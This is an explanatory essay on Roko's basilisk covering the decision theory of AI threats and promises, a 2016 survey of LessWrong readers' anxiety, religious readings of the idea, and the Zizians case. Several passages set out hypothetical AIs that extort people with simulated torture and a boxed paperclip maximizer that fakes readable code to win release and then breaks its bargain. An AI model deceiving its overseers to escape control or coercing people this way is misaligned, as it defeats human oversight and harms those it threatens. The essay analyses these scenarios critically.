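The point of refusing threats is to leave nobody with a reason to make them. This suggests another baseline, which is what the AI would have done if it had been sure that its demand would change nobody's behavior. If it would have uploaded everybody, people who reliably refuse give it no reason to leave anyone out. If it would have uploaded nobody, refusing only makes them miss the upload. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice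 between them depends on what is at issue.

This baseline gives a different answer from the moral one in the case of the slave. His owner beats him every day for reasons unrelated to the task, so refusing would not protect him. By the moral baseline he is being threatened, but he may still be wise to do the task.

LessWrong users ran into the same problem in February 2010 while discussing Armstrong's boxed AI. One of them imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts to torture them, and then offers to stop in return for something. In that user's view, people should refuse if the AI began the torture to get a concession, but accept if it tortures for enjoyment, because stopping would then be a real benefit. Another user agreed but saw a loophole: the AI might have decided a billion years earlier to enjoy torture so that it could later offer to stop. To guard against this, people would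 have to examine the origins of the AI's tastes as well as its present motives.

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, proposed a similar baseline in that discussion. He suggested comparing a proposal with what would happen if each side went about its own business without trying to influence the other. He said he didn't know whether anyone could define this rigorously. A critic replied that nothing in decision theory makes inaction the default, even though people find it natural to treat it that way. Somebody who could make 1,000 paperclips and offers to make 100 could equally be described as threatening to make 900 fewer than possible.

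The advice to refuse threats and accept offers is incomplete without a definition of the default. The default is easy to identify for a human robber, because everybody knows what he would do if robbery never worked. Identifying it for a superintelligence might require knowing a great deal about its goals, and people in 2010 knew nothing about them.

### Which costs the AI more?

The economist Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise burdens the person who made it when it works, because keeping it means rewarding everyone who complied, whereas a threat does so when it fails, because carrying it out means punishing everyone who refused.

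Suppose an AI makes its proposal to 100 people, and that it costs 1 unit to punish or reward each of them:

| People who help | Cost of carrying out the threat | Cost of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

Baldwin uses this difference to explain why governments enforce the law with punishments. Most people obey, so punishing the few who don't is much cheaper than rewarding everybody else. He argues that promises become more attractive as the chance of success falls. Roko's AI had a low chance of success, since Roko knew of nobody who gave nearly all of their spare money to any charity. If the AI expected one person in a hundred to help, rewarding the helpers with uploads would take fewer resources than punishing everyone else, as long as each upload took less than 99 times the resources of each punishment.

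The costs need not be equal, though. Let *c* be the cost of one punishment, *u* the cost of one upload, and *p* the share of people who help. The threat is cheaper if:

(1 − *p*) × *c* < *p* × *u*

Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *c* / (*c* + *u*). Suppose that a year of simulated life takes the same resources whether it is pleasant or horrible, and that the AI promises its helpers 1,000 years. If it threatens everyone else with one year of torture, the threat takes fewer resources than the promise if more than about 0.1% of people help. If it threatens them with a billion years, more than 99.9999% would have to help.

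Schelling also noted that someone who promises more than necessary must still deliver all of it, while someone who threatens more than necessary loses nothing extra if the threat works. He compared a man who threatens to set off a grenade, killing himself and his opponent, with one who threatens to release tear gas. If the opponent gives in, neither weapon is used, so the grenade does the man no more harm than the gas. This may be one reason why imaginary punishments grow so easily. In retellings of the basilisk, the torture lasts for billions of years or forever, and nobody has to work out what resources it would take, whereas an AI that promised everyone a billion years of happiness would have to find the computing power to provide it.

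Threateners do have a reason for restraint, because threats sometimes fail. In Schelling's model, a threatener gains 1 unit if the target complies and loses *Y* if he carries out the threat. The target gains 1 by defying him and loses *X* if he punishes her. Instead of threatening certain punishment, he can threaten it with probability *π*. She has a reason to comply if:

*π* > 1 / (1 + *X*)

If *X* is 9, any risk above 10% is enough. Suppose *Y* is 20 and the threat has a 10% chance of failing for some unrelated reason, perhaps because she never hears about it. A threat of certain punishment is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 units to him on average, so he shouldn't make it. If the risk of punishment is just above 10%, the threat is worth about 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.7 units. Schelling also suggests using a lottery to shrink a promise when the only available favor is bigger than necessary.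 For example, an AI could promise to upload one helper in ten.

The calculation is different for a benevolent AI. It wants people to live good lives, so it gives up little by uploading someone who helps. It would dislike leaving out someone it could have saved, but it has to do so only if she refuses. For this AI, the plan to upload everyone else is therefore like a threat, which also has to be carried out only if the target refuses.

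Threats and offers also differ in the harm that mistakes cause. Schelling mentions guard dogs that bite people who weren't trespassing. An AI working from patchy records of 2010 would sometimes confuse people who helped with people who didn't. If it were rewarding people with uploads, it would give them to some who hadn't helped and fail to give them to some who had. If it were punishing people, it would torture some who had done everything it asked.

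In *Threats and Promises*, Eaton and Engers study how governments try to influence one another over the environment. They say that either threats or promises could produce an efficient result under perfect information. When the parties don't know each other's costs and benefits, both methods can be wasteful. The basilisk is an extreme case of this, because the target doesn't even know whether the other party will exist.

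### Would the AI keep its promise?

An AI that follows causal decision theory would neither reward people nor punish them, because neither would change how much they had already helped it. An AI that still needs people's trust is an exception, because giving the rewards it promised is a good way to get more help later.

An AI that follows a logical decision theory might pay, like the man in the desert, but only if people's help depended on what it would really do. With *b* as the value of one person's help, and *d* as the part of *p* that depends on the AI's real policy, keeping the promise is worthwhile if:

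*d* × *b* > *p* × *u*

The condition for offers is easier to meet than the one for threats. If every helper was responding to the real policy, so that *d* equals *p*, one person's help only has to be worth more than one upload. For a threat with 1% compliance, it would have to be worth more than 99 punishments. But if people helped because of something they read on a blog, *d* is zero, and the AI does best by keeping the help and not using computing power to upload anyone.

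Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, argues against expecting repayment. He complains that people imagine agents who follow logical decision theories as friendly to one another, when all they do is pursue their own goals. In his example, a being puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another without trying to predict anything, and a follower of logical decision theory takes both. Taking only one box makes sense only when the predictor's action depends on the choice.

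Soares's main example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Humans have it locked up and will release it in return for half of the reachable universe. They study its code, can't understand all of it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. That gives them a quarter of the reachable universe on average, so they let it out. Later the AI realizes that they were guessing. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so by keeping the bargain it would lose half its paperclips and gain nothing.

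An honest AI would want people to be able to read its mind, but Soares points out that a dishonest AI would want even more to seem readable. It could leave a few obscure parts in its code that humans would overlook but more capable minds would understand. It could then cheat humans and still be trustworthy to everyone else. He thinks people who could rule this out would know enough about minds to build a friendly AI, and wouldn't need the bargain.

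Soares thinks asking for less doesn't help much. Even if humans wanted only one star system out of the whole reachable universe, the AI would keep it if it were sure enough that their decision hadn't depended on its real intentions. He thinks the AI could become that sure, and estimates that it would take evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, or odds of roughly 1 in 4 × 10²².

He also considers humans who try to bargain with simulated copies of the AI. They promise that if they survive, they will run many copies of it and reward those that were kind, so that it can never be sure it isn't one of them. Suppose the AI would have to give up half of the universe and would get back 1% of the total as a reward. It would end up with 51% if it cooperated and 100% if it refused. Humans could instead threaten to make the copies suffer, which reverses the roles in the basilisk. Soares gives this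 threat no better chance of working than the basilisk. He expects the AI to ignore it because an agent that gives in to such threats will receive more of them, though he calls this a strong guess.

His argument is convincing for an AI that doesn't care about people, but it doesn't apply to one that does, which he thinks would be very hard to build. However, an AI that is kind enough to upload its helpers when it has nothing to gain is probably kind enough to upload everybody else, so a person who trusts it completely has little reason to help it for the sake of the reward. The promise gives her a reason to help only if she believes that the AI will be generous to her but not to other people.

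### Why people might make it easier to receive offers

The follow-through problem affects both threats and offers, but people respond to them differently. Someone who could benefit from accepting an offer wants the other side to know that she would accept, and wants to be able to check that it will deliver what it promised. Someone who might be threatened is better off if the threatener can't reach her, can't tell what frightens her, or expects her to refuse.

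Baldwin describes a similar pattern in politics, where threats usually cause fear and resistance and leave the target less willing to cooperate later, while promises tend to cause hope and attraction. If a future AI could reward people, some might spend years developing ways to read its code and prove that it would keep its word. Few would put in the same effort to give a torturer more influence over them. The correlation that acausal deals need is therefore more likely to arise for offers than for threats.

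The builders also have an interest in whether they program the AI to reward helpers or to punish everyone else. They would presumably be the first to receive a reward, so they would have a reason to keep it in the code. A punishment clause protects no one once the AI is finished, and a mistake in it could endanger the builders themselves. These incentives don't show that an AI would reward anyone, but they make an AI that rewards its helpers somewhat less strange than one that tortures everyone else.

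### What happens after the upload?

Someone who agrees to be uploaded gives whoever runs the computer control over her mind. An AI running it could pause her, slow her down, copy her or change what she sees and hears. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which acts on a person's body, from coercion that acts on her will through threats. He reports that prisoners may feel unable to refuse guards' requests because the guards control so much of their lives. An uploaded person would depend on the AI even more than prisoners depend on guards, because the AI would control her thinking as well as her surroundings.

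Uploading a person also gives the AI something new to threaten to take away. Baldwin observed that a reward can make a later threat possible, because people come to expect what they have been given. Once uploaded, a person comes to expect another thousand years of life that nobody owed her before, and the AI can threaten to switch her off.

Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' rights and then returns them one at a time in exchange for unpleasant work. Each exchange looks like an offer compared with the subjects' situation the day before, but Zimmerman calls it coercive because the dictator removed the rights himself. An AI might do the same to an upload by cutting her off from her family and then offering her an hour with them for each day's labor.

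Suppose again that a good upload is worth 100 to her, and that one in which the AI mistreats her is worth −1,000. If *k* is the chance of mistreatment and helping costs her 10, she should accept only if:

(1 − *k*) × 100 − *k* × 1,000 > 10

This means *k* must be below about 8%. If mistreatment were a million times as bad as a good upload is good, *k* would have to be below about one in a million. Someone who worries about the tiny chance of a basilisk should worry even more about being mistreated as an upload, since she would have given the AI the scan herself.

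An uploaded person could be in danger even if the original AI never broke its promise, because somebody else might steal the scan or the AI might sell it. Soares suggests that a paperclip maximizer might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans in paperclips. He hopes that kind aliens would buy them and give the people somewhere to live, but he doesn't assume that the aliens would be kind, and a cruel buyer could also pay in paperclips.

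### Heaven, hell and protection

One AI can make both proposals at once, uploading its helpers into a pleasant world and torturing everyone else. In the example with 100 people, where each simulation takes 1 unit of resources, the AI uses 100 units whether everybody helps or nobody does. It loses the savings it would get from a threat that everyone obeyed or an offer that everyone ignored. But the gap between what helpers and refusers get is much larger. If a person values torture at −1,000 and the upload at 100, the two outcomes differ by 1,100 for her.

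Someone with a policy of refusing threats can sensibly test a proposal by imagining it without the threat of torture. If she would still accept, she can do so without rewarding the threat, but if she wouldn't, the threat is her reason for accepting. The test stops an AI from disguising a threat by adding a small reward, if she is honest with herself about her reasons.

Even a pure threat contains a promise, because it can work only if the target believes that complying will keep her safe. Baldwin therefore treats a guarantee not to punish as a separate commitment. The basilisk's targets have no such guarantee. An AI willing to torture people for giving too little might find another reason to torture those who gave enough, and it would already have power over any helper who had accepted an upload.

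A second AI could offer protection. In a 2015 discussion of the basilisk, the LessWrong user NancyLebovitz suggested that a confined AI might claim to be the only thing that could protect humanity from the basilisk. A friendly AI might really provide that protection, as Yudkowsky expected, but a frightened person has no easy way to recognize one. On Zimmerman's account, the deal is coercive if the protector helped create the danger. He imagines someone who removes the life jacket from a boat, waits for the boat to capsize, and then offers to rescue the passenger for his life savings. An AI that spread stories about the basilisk and then sold protection from it would be doing much the same.

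### Can threateners exploit compassion?

Wei Dai raised a wider problem in the discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI. A friendly AI cares about simulated people, so a hostile AI can extort things from it by threatening to torture them. He thought the friendly AI couldn't do the same to a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't care who suffers.

Other users replied that someone could threaten a paperclip maximizer's paperclips. But making a million paperclips and then melting them would leave the maximizer no worse off, and simulated paperclips presumably don't count. To do any harm, a threatener would have to destroy paperclips that the maximizer already has. He can threaten a compassionate agent without touching anything that belongs to it, because he can create simulated people on his own computers and make them suffer. Each one makes the world worse from the agent's point of view. Wei Dai compared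 this to a negotiation in which one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds one.

Another user answered that a wise friendly AI would ignore threats of torture, just as a wise paperclip maximizer would ignore threats to its paperclips, and that both would consider offers. If this works, the hostages have no bargaining value. Wei Dai thought this would be an excellent result but that somebody still had to prove it. The disagreement matters most when a threatener misjudges his target or carries out threats regardless, because the compassionate agent then loses far more than the paperclip maximizer could.

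A compassionate agent and a paperclip maximizer differ much less in their openness to offers than in their vulnerability to threats. Someone with spare metal can offer the maximizer more paperclips, just as someone with spare computing power can offer the compassionate agent more happy simulated lives. Compassion therefore gives an agent more to trade for as well as more to lose. An AI without compassion would not necessarily be safer, at least for the people who have to live with that AI.

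### What would make an offer safer to accept?

The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe three ways to make a commitment believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. An AI could try to reduce its freedom of action by publishing code that it has no power to alter. It could try to change its payoffs by handing over something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. Manipulating risk is less useful here because the person considering an upload wants less risk.

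Rewarding the person first would help more than most technical measures, because she wouldn't have to trust the AI to reward her after it got what it wanted. But uploading her in advance would also put her in its custody immediately. She would be safer with a reward she could control herself, such as money or a treatment for her existing body. The basilisk's AI can't reward anyone in advance, because it doesn't exist when people have to decide whether to help create it.

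If she wants an upload, somebody other than the AI should run it. An independent trustee could hold the scan and the keys to the computer, and the upload should be able to contact outsiders and switch herself off permanently. If she could move between several providers, it would be harder for any one of them to close off her alternatives, but each move would create another opportunity for someone to keep a copy.

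She should also find out what happens if she says no. If the AI would upload her anyway, she gains nothing by helping it. If it answers that refusing will make her worse off, the offer is partly a threat. A healthy person can often wait until better safeguards exist, but a dying one may have to choose between an untrustworthy upload and none.

No trustee could completely solve the problem of copies. Unlike a patient who leaves a hospital, an upload who leaves a provider's computer may leave an identical mind behind. Even if the provider deletes that copy in front of witnesses, the upload can't be certain it was the only one.

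## Whom did the idea frighten, and did it change what anyone did?

The earliest reports of distress are hard to check. Roko wrote that the person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares wanted to remain anonymous, and Yudkowsky didn't say in his deletion notice how many readers had suffered psychological damage or what had happened to them.

Roko's own case is better documented, because he described it himself. By December 2010 he regretted the basilisk and wished he had never come across the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he later tried to leave LessWrong's ideas behind entirely.

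The site's editors report that some people became severely distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly, and that others worked through it and calmed down. They don't say how many distressed readers emailed them. In the discussion under Bensinger's 2015 post, one commenter's impression was that the person who had taken it worst felt emotions extremely strongly and was prone to anxiety and obsession. When another reader asked, "So do I have to worry or not?", Bensinger answered, "No".

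A few people clearly suffered, but stories like these can't show how common it was. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. Gwern found it funny that so many outsiders claimed to know exactly whom it affected and how, without knowing any of those people.

### What did the 2016 survey find?

The LessWrong Diaspora Survey of 2016 is the only attempt to count the people whom the idea frightened. It covered a "diaspora" because many of the forum's users had moved to other sites. Only 13% of those who answered a question about LessWrong still read it regularly, while 64% regularly read the blog Slate Star Codex. The organiser included a long set of questions about the basilisk because one or two would have left too much room for speculation.

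Of the 2,077 people who answered the first of these questions, 1,521 knew what the basilisk was. Only about a fifth of those who had read the argument had read it in Roko's post, and almost as many had found it on RationalWiki. The main results were:

| Question | People who answered | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 1,469 | 5.1% | 23.1% | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 1,606 | 8.8% | 11.8% | 79.4% |
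| Are you worrying about it now? | 1,611 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 94.5% |

The qualified yes to the first question was that the argument is correct but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons. For the other two questions, it was "Yes but only because I worry about everything". Counting both plain and qualified yeses, 20.6% had felt some anxiety.

Of 1,469 respondents, 75 (5.1%) called the argument correct. The organiser had expected no more than a couple of percent, and regretted not including a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Pollsters find that around 4% of people will agree to almost anything, out of mischief or carelessness, which would be about 59 people in a group this size.

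Eight of the 75 said elsewhere in the survey that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. Without them, the figure falls to 4.6%. Another eight people skipped the first question about the basilisk but answered the question after the set. Counting all of them as believers would raise the figure to only 5.6%.

Another question was whether ideas like the basilisk are dangerous. Only 36 of the 75 thought they were dangerous because of decision theory. Someone who believed that a future AI would torture people for knowing about it should presumably have chosen that answer, which suggests that the share of real believers was closer to 2% than 5%. Among all respondents, 199 saw a danger from decision theory, while 253 thought such ideas were dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish.

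The organiser also asked for the longest time that people had spent worrying:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

Of the 804 people who had worried at all, 711 (88%) had worried for an hour or less. The organiser's summary gives 93.8%, but that figure includes the people who had never worried. Four people said they had worried for years.

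These answers don't fit well with the earlier ones, in which only 331 people said they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Many of the others probably counted a minute spent thinking about it as worry. The 93 people who had worried for a day or more, about 6% of those who answered, are a better guide to how many found it a real burden.

### Who was most likely to worry?

Slate's article had suggested that belief in the basilisk might be "a referendum on autism". The survey gives this some support, because autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. But respondents with anxiety disorders were much more likely to have felt anxious, as were those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts that are hard to dismiss. Respondents with schizophrenia seemed less likely to have worried, which surprised the organiser, though there may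 have been too few of them to tell.

These links show who worried, but not why. Someone with an anxiety disorder is more likely to be anxious about almost anything, so the survey can't show that the basilisk has a particular effect on such people. Testing that would have required the same questions about other threats, such as nuclear war or cancer.

The people who answered had also chosen to take part, so the percentages can't be generalised to all LessWrong readers, let alone the public. Anyone badly hurt by the idea had a good reason to leave the community, as Roko did, or to avoid a survey that kept mentioning it. On the other hand, the organiser suspected that a page of questions repeating the words "basilisk" and "worry" had worried a few people. RationalWiki's editors call the result statistically invalid but still see evidence of continuing concern six years after the post. That seems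 fair, because the survey is good evidence that lasting fear existed among the people who answered but was rare.

### Why could it frighten people who thought it was false?

More respondents felt anxious about the basilisk (331) than called the argument correct without qualification (75), so at least 256 of the anxious respondents did not fully endorse it.

Part of the explanation is that the argument makes knowing about it dangerous. Someone who fears the basilisk may think that looking into it for reassurance will make things worse, because reading more about it is supposed to make her a better target. She can't unlearn it, either. *Roko's basilisk* quotes a reader who compared it to The Game, a joke whose players lose whenever they remember that they are playing.

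Her worry can also seem to increase the danger. Roko had written that the AI would be even more likely to punish a donor who thought about giving more to escape punishment. Psychologists who study OCD describe a similar mistake, called thought–action fusion, in which a person feels that thinking about something terrible makes it more likely to happen. A therapist can usually point out that thoughts don't have this power, but Roko's argument offered a reason to believe that they do in this case.

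Yudkowsky told Roko to try not to think about the idea, which is the obvious response. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average, the bear came to mind more than once a minute. When these students were later allowed to think about it, they did so more often than students who had been allowed to from the start. Later studies have generally found that this rebound is modest.

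Thinking about a white bear is harmless, while somebody who takes the basilisk seriously may feel that each failure to suppress the thought has put her in more danger. That makes the thought more upsetting and probably harder to ignore next time. But most survey respondents who worried stopped within an hour, so this cycle can't have lasted long for many of them.

Roko's demand was especially hard on people with a strict conscience. Scrupulosity is a form of OCD in which someone is obsessively afraid of having sinned or done wrong. Pointing out how much such a person already gives to charity doesn't reassure them when the AI expects 100% of their disposable income. Roko's readers also already worried about whether they were doing enough to save the world, and some had moved cities or changed careers because of it. The survey's link with OCD is consistent with this explanation, but the survey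 didn't cover scrupulosity.

Deleting the refutations along with the post made matters worse for anyone who was already frightened, though RationalWiki notes that people can't always reason their way out of a fear they reasoned their way into. It suggests spending time with people who have never heard of the basilisk, preferably not philosophers, and seeing a therapist if the anxiety continues. It also points out that nobody has to obey a decision theory that gives terrible results.

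That last suggestion is more useful than it may look, because the basilisk troubled people who were trying to follow an argument wherever it led. Someone who can say "I don't know what is wrong with this, but I'm not going to act on it" doesn't have to refute the argument before she can sleep.

### Is it a religious story?

The fear of punishment by a being that knows one's thoughts is much older than computers. The anthropologist Beth Singler compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and studied it as an example of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not regard them as religious. In *Don’t Read This Post* (2016), she said she would leave the argument's logic aside and look at how forums such as LessWrong draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular.

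Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes a community of people who want to perfect human reason and deride religion as its opposite, yet return to religious stories when they imagine a superintelligence with plans of its own. In Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, Singler says this is interesting because the community is explicitly secular.

The idea resembles religion in several ways. At least in versions with simulated copies, the AI judges people after death and sends some of them to a kind of hell. It condemns them for keeping money they should have given to the cause, and merely hearing about it changes their obligations. *Roko's basilisk* says that much of the article will make more sense if readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

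However, some of the resemblance to the Last Judgment comes from later retellings. Singler describes Roko's AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable" and says that it would punish people from the past through perfect simulations of them. Roko's own version, in which living donors might suffer under a badly designed AI, is less similar.

A more serious objection is that implicit religion is supposed to involve commitment, and hardly anyone was committed to the basilisk. Nearly 72% of the survey's respondents rejected the argument. Roko, who would be the prophet of this religion, wanted to prevent the AI from existing. When the New York Times wrote in 2025 that rationalists like to talk about the basilisk, a LessWrong user replied sarcastically that every meetup starts with "the prayer to the Basilisk".

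The religious comparison also doesn't show whether the threat is real. A prediction can resemble a sermon and still be correct, so rejecting the basilisk requires arguments about its decision theory and its probability. Singler deliberately avoided judging whether the threat is real, but people who quote the comparison to mock LessWrong often imply that it isn't.

Her reading fits the community's wider hopes and fears about AI better than it fits the basilisk. Many members believed that a superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, and they organised their lives around that belief, giving money and years of work. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, has said that this all-or-nothing thinking already goes some way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. The basilisk is a strange story that a few members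 told and most of the others disliked.

### Did it recruit donors or researchers?

If the threat worked as popular versions claim, some people should have given money or taken jobs in AI to escape punishment. Bensinger complained in 2015 that sites repeated this claim without citing any cases. The survey's organiser looked for evidence in respondents' reported donations to MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

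People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated. This difference depends on very few people, so it is weak evidence that the basilisk prompted donations. Suppose that 5% of the other respondents had donated. At that rate, 75 believers would include about four donors, and at double the rate, seven or eight. A few people who answered as a joke, or a few donors who had read more of LessWrong than most people, could account for the difference.

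The amounts were also small. The 75 believers' typical donations were higher than other people's, but together they gave only about $6,600, or about $88 each on average. That was roughly 5% of the total, in proportion to their numbers. The organiser warned that nobody had checked these figures, so one person lying about a large donation could distort them.

People who had ever worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely to have donated. The most common gift among them was $10, far less than would satisfy an AI that wants all of their disposable income. Those who did not endorse their own worry gave less on average than everybody else.

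The organiser's explanation was that someone who can worry about the basilisk is probably already worried about AI, and gives to MIRI for that reason. The survey can't test this, because anyone who fears the basilisk also counts as fearing AI. But people who believed the Institute's ordinary appeal for money already had a strong reason to give, without any threat of torture. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the Institute used to claim that each dollar donated saved eight lives.

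Deliberately using the basilisk to raise money would also be risky under the theory behind it, because if the threat worked, the AI would have a stronger reason to carry it out. The organiser made this point in response to the suspicion that MIRI was secretly profiting from the fear, and asked anyone who still made the accusation to produce hard evidence. In 2014 MIRI did ask LessWrong users for frightening stories about how an AI might take over the world, a request that RationalWiki's editors describe as marketing. But such stories warn people against carelessly building a dangerous AI, rather than threatening those who don't help build one.

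Some people outside the survey did take the idea seriously. Michael Anissimov, who had already left his job as MIRI's advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to, but that isn't evidence that he acted on it. Roko told a commenter that he was carrying out his lottery plan, so he may have bought some tickets. Other users looked for ways to erase their traces, which would have protected them from being copied in the future but not helped the AI.

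There is one report of a similar threat changing someone's decision on the spot. In 2015 a LessWrong user called Val wrote that, as far as they knew, at least one player in the AI-box experiment had won by threatening to torture simulations of the person guarding the box, who might be one of them. Even if the story is true, unlike someone who reads about the basilisk, the guard was talking to an "AI" that had made an explicit threat and was waiting for an answer. The guard was also playing a game and had little to lose by giving in.

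The clearest change in behavior was on LessWrong, where moderators spent five years deleting comments about the basilisk. There is no documented case of anyone joining an AI project because the idea scared them.

### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

In 2025, the basilisk became associated with a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, when police linked the group to six deaths. The name comes from Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom prosecutors describe as the group's leader. The members don't use the name or agree that they are a group.

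LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to help save the world by working in technology and donating part of her income. Beam (2025) reports in *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* that LaSota couldn't stop thinking about the basilisk. Salamon, who met her that year at a workshop on AI safety, remembered long walks on which LaSota agonised over whether her efforts to stop AI from going rogue would help or backfire.

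LaSota feared nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

She didn't stop, and in 2017 she began recruiting people to live together on boats, partly to save rent and partly to gather a group that would save the world. If she still believed the threat, she was defying it. According to Beam, she also became obsessed with a theory that she took to mean one should never back down from a confrontation. Beam doesn't name the theory, but *The Zizians*, Mojave's hostile account of the group, puts functional decision theory first among the group's ideas and the basilisk fourth.

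If that was the theory, she had misread it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares would sometimes pay a blackmailer, and a dispute with a landlord over unpaid rent involves no superhuman predictor.

The known facts about the deaths point to more ordinary motives. Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord in Vallejo, California, was trying to evict members of the group in November 2022 when several people stabbed him. He shot two of them, and one died. A couple in Pennsylvania, the parents of another member, were shot dead at the end of that year. Lind was killed in January 2025, and prosecutors allege that the aim was to stop him from testifying about the stabbing. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont.

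Nobody has publicly shown that fear of the basilisk led to any of these deaths. Beam writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental health problems. Jessica Taylor, a rationalist who had been friendly with some of the group, thought they simply looked like a violent gang after the attack on Lind. The Nation (2025) describes them as tech enthusiasts who became radicalised on Discord and internet forums, where many ideas besides the basilisk could have influenced them.

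Living in a community preoccupied with the end of the world may still have mattered. LaSota's blog shows that she found the idea of endless torture by AIs believable, and her group had cut itself off from people who might have talked her out of it. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that there was about a 55% chance she would have led a different cult if she had never discovered rationalism. His guess concerns the whole movement, and the basilisk alone presumably made less difference.

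The criminal cases were still open in late 2026. At the start of that year, seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported that one of them left jail in Maryland on bail in February. Associated Press' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that the Pennsylvania couple's daughter now faces murder charges.

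When Beam wrote in July 2025, LaSota had not been charged with carrying out any of the killings, though prosecutors suggested that she was the force behind them. Her lawyer in Pennsylvania, where she was charged with obstruction and disorderly conduct, said she was innocent. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself against federal gun charges. The trial over the first attack on Lind is due to begin in January 2027 and may produce better evidence of what the attackers believed.
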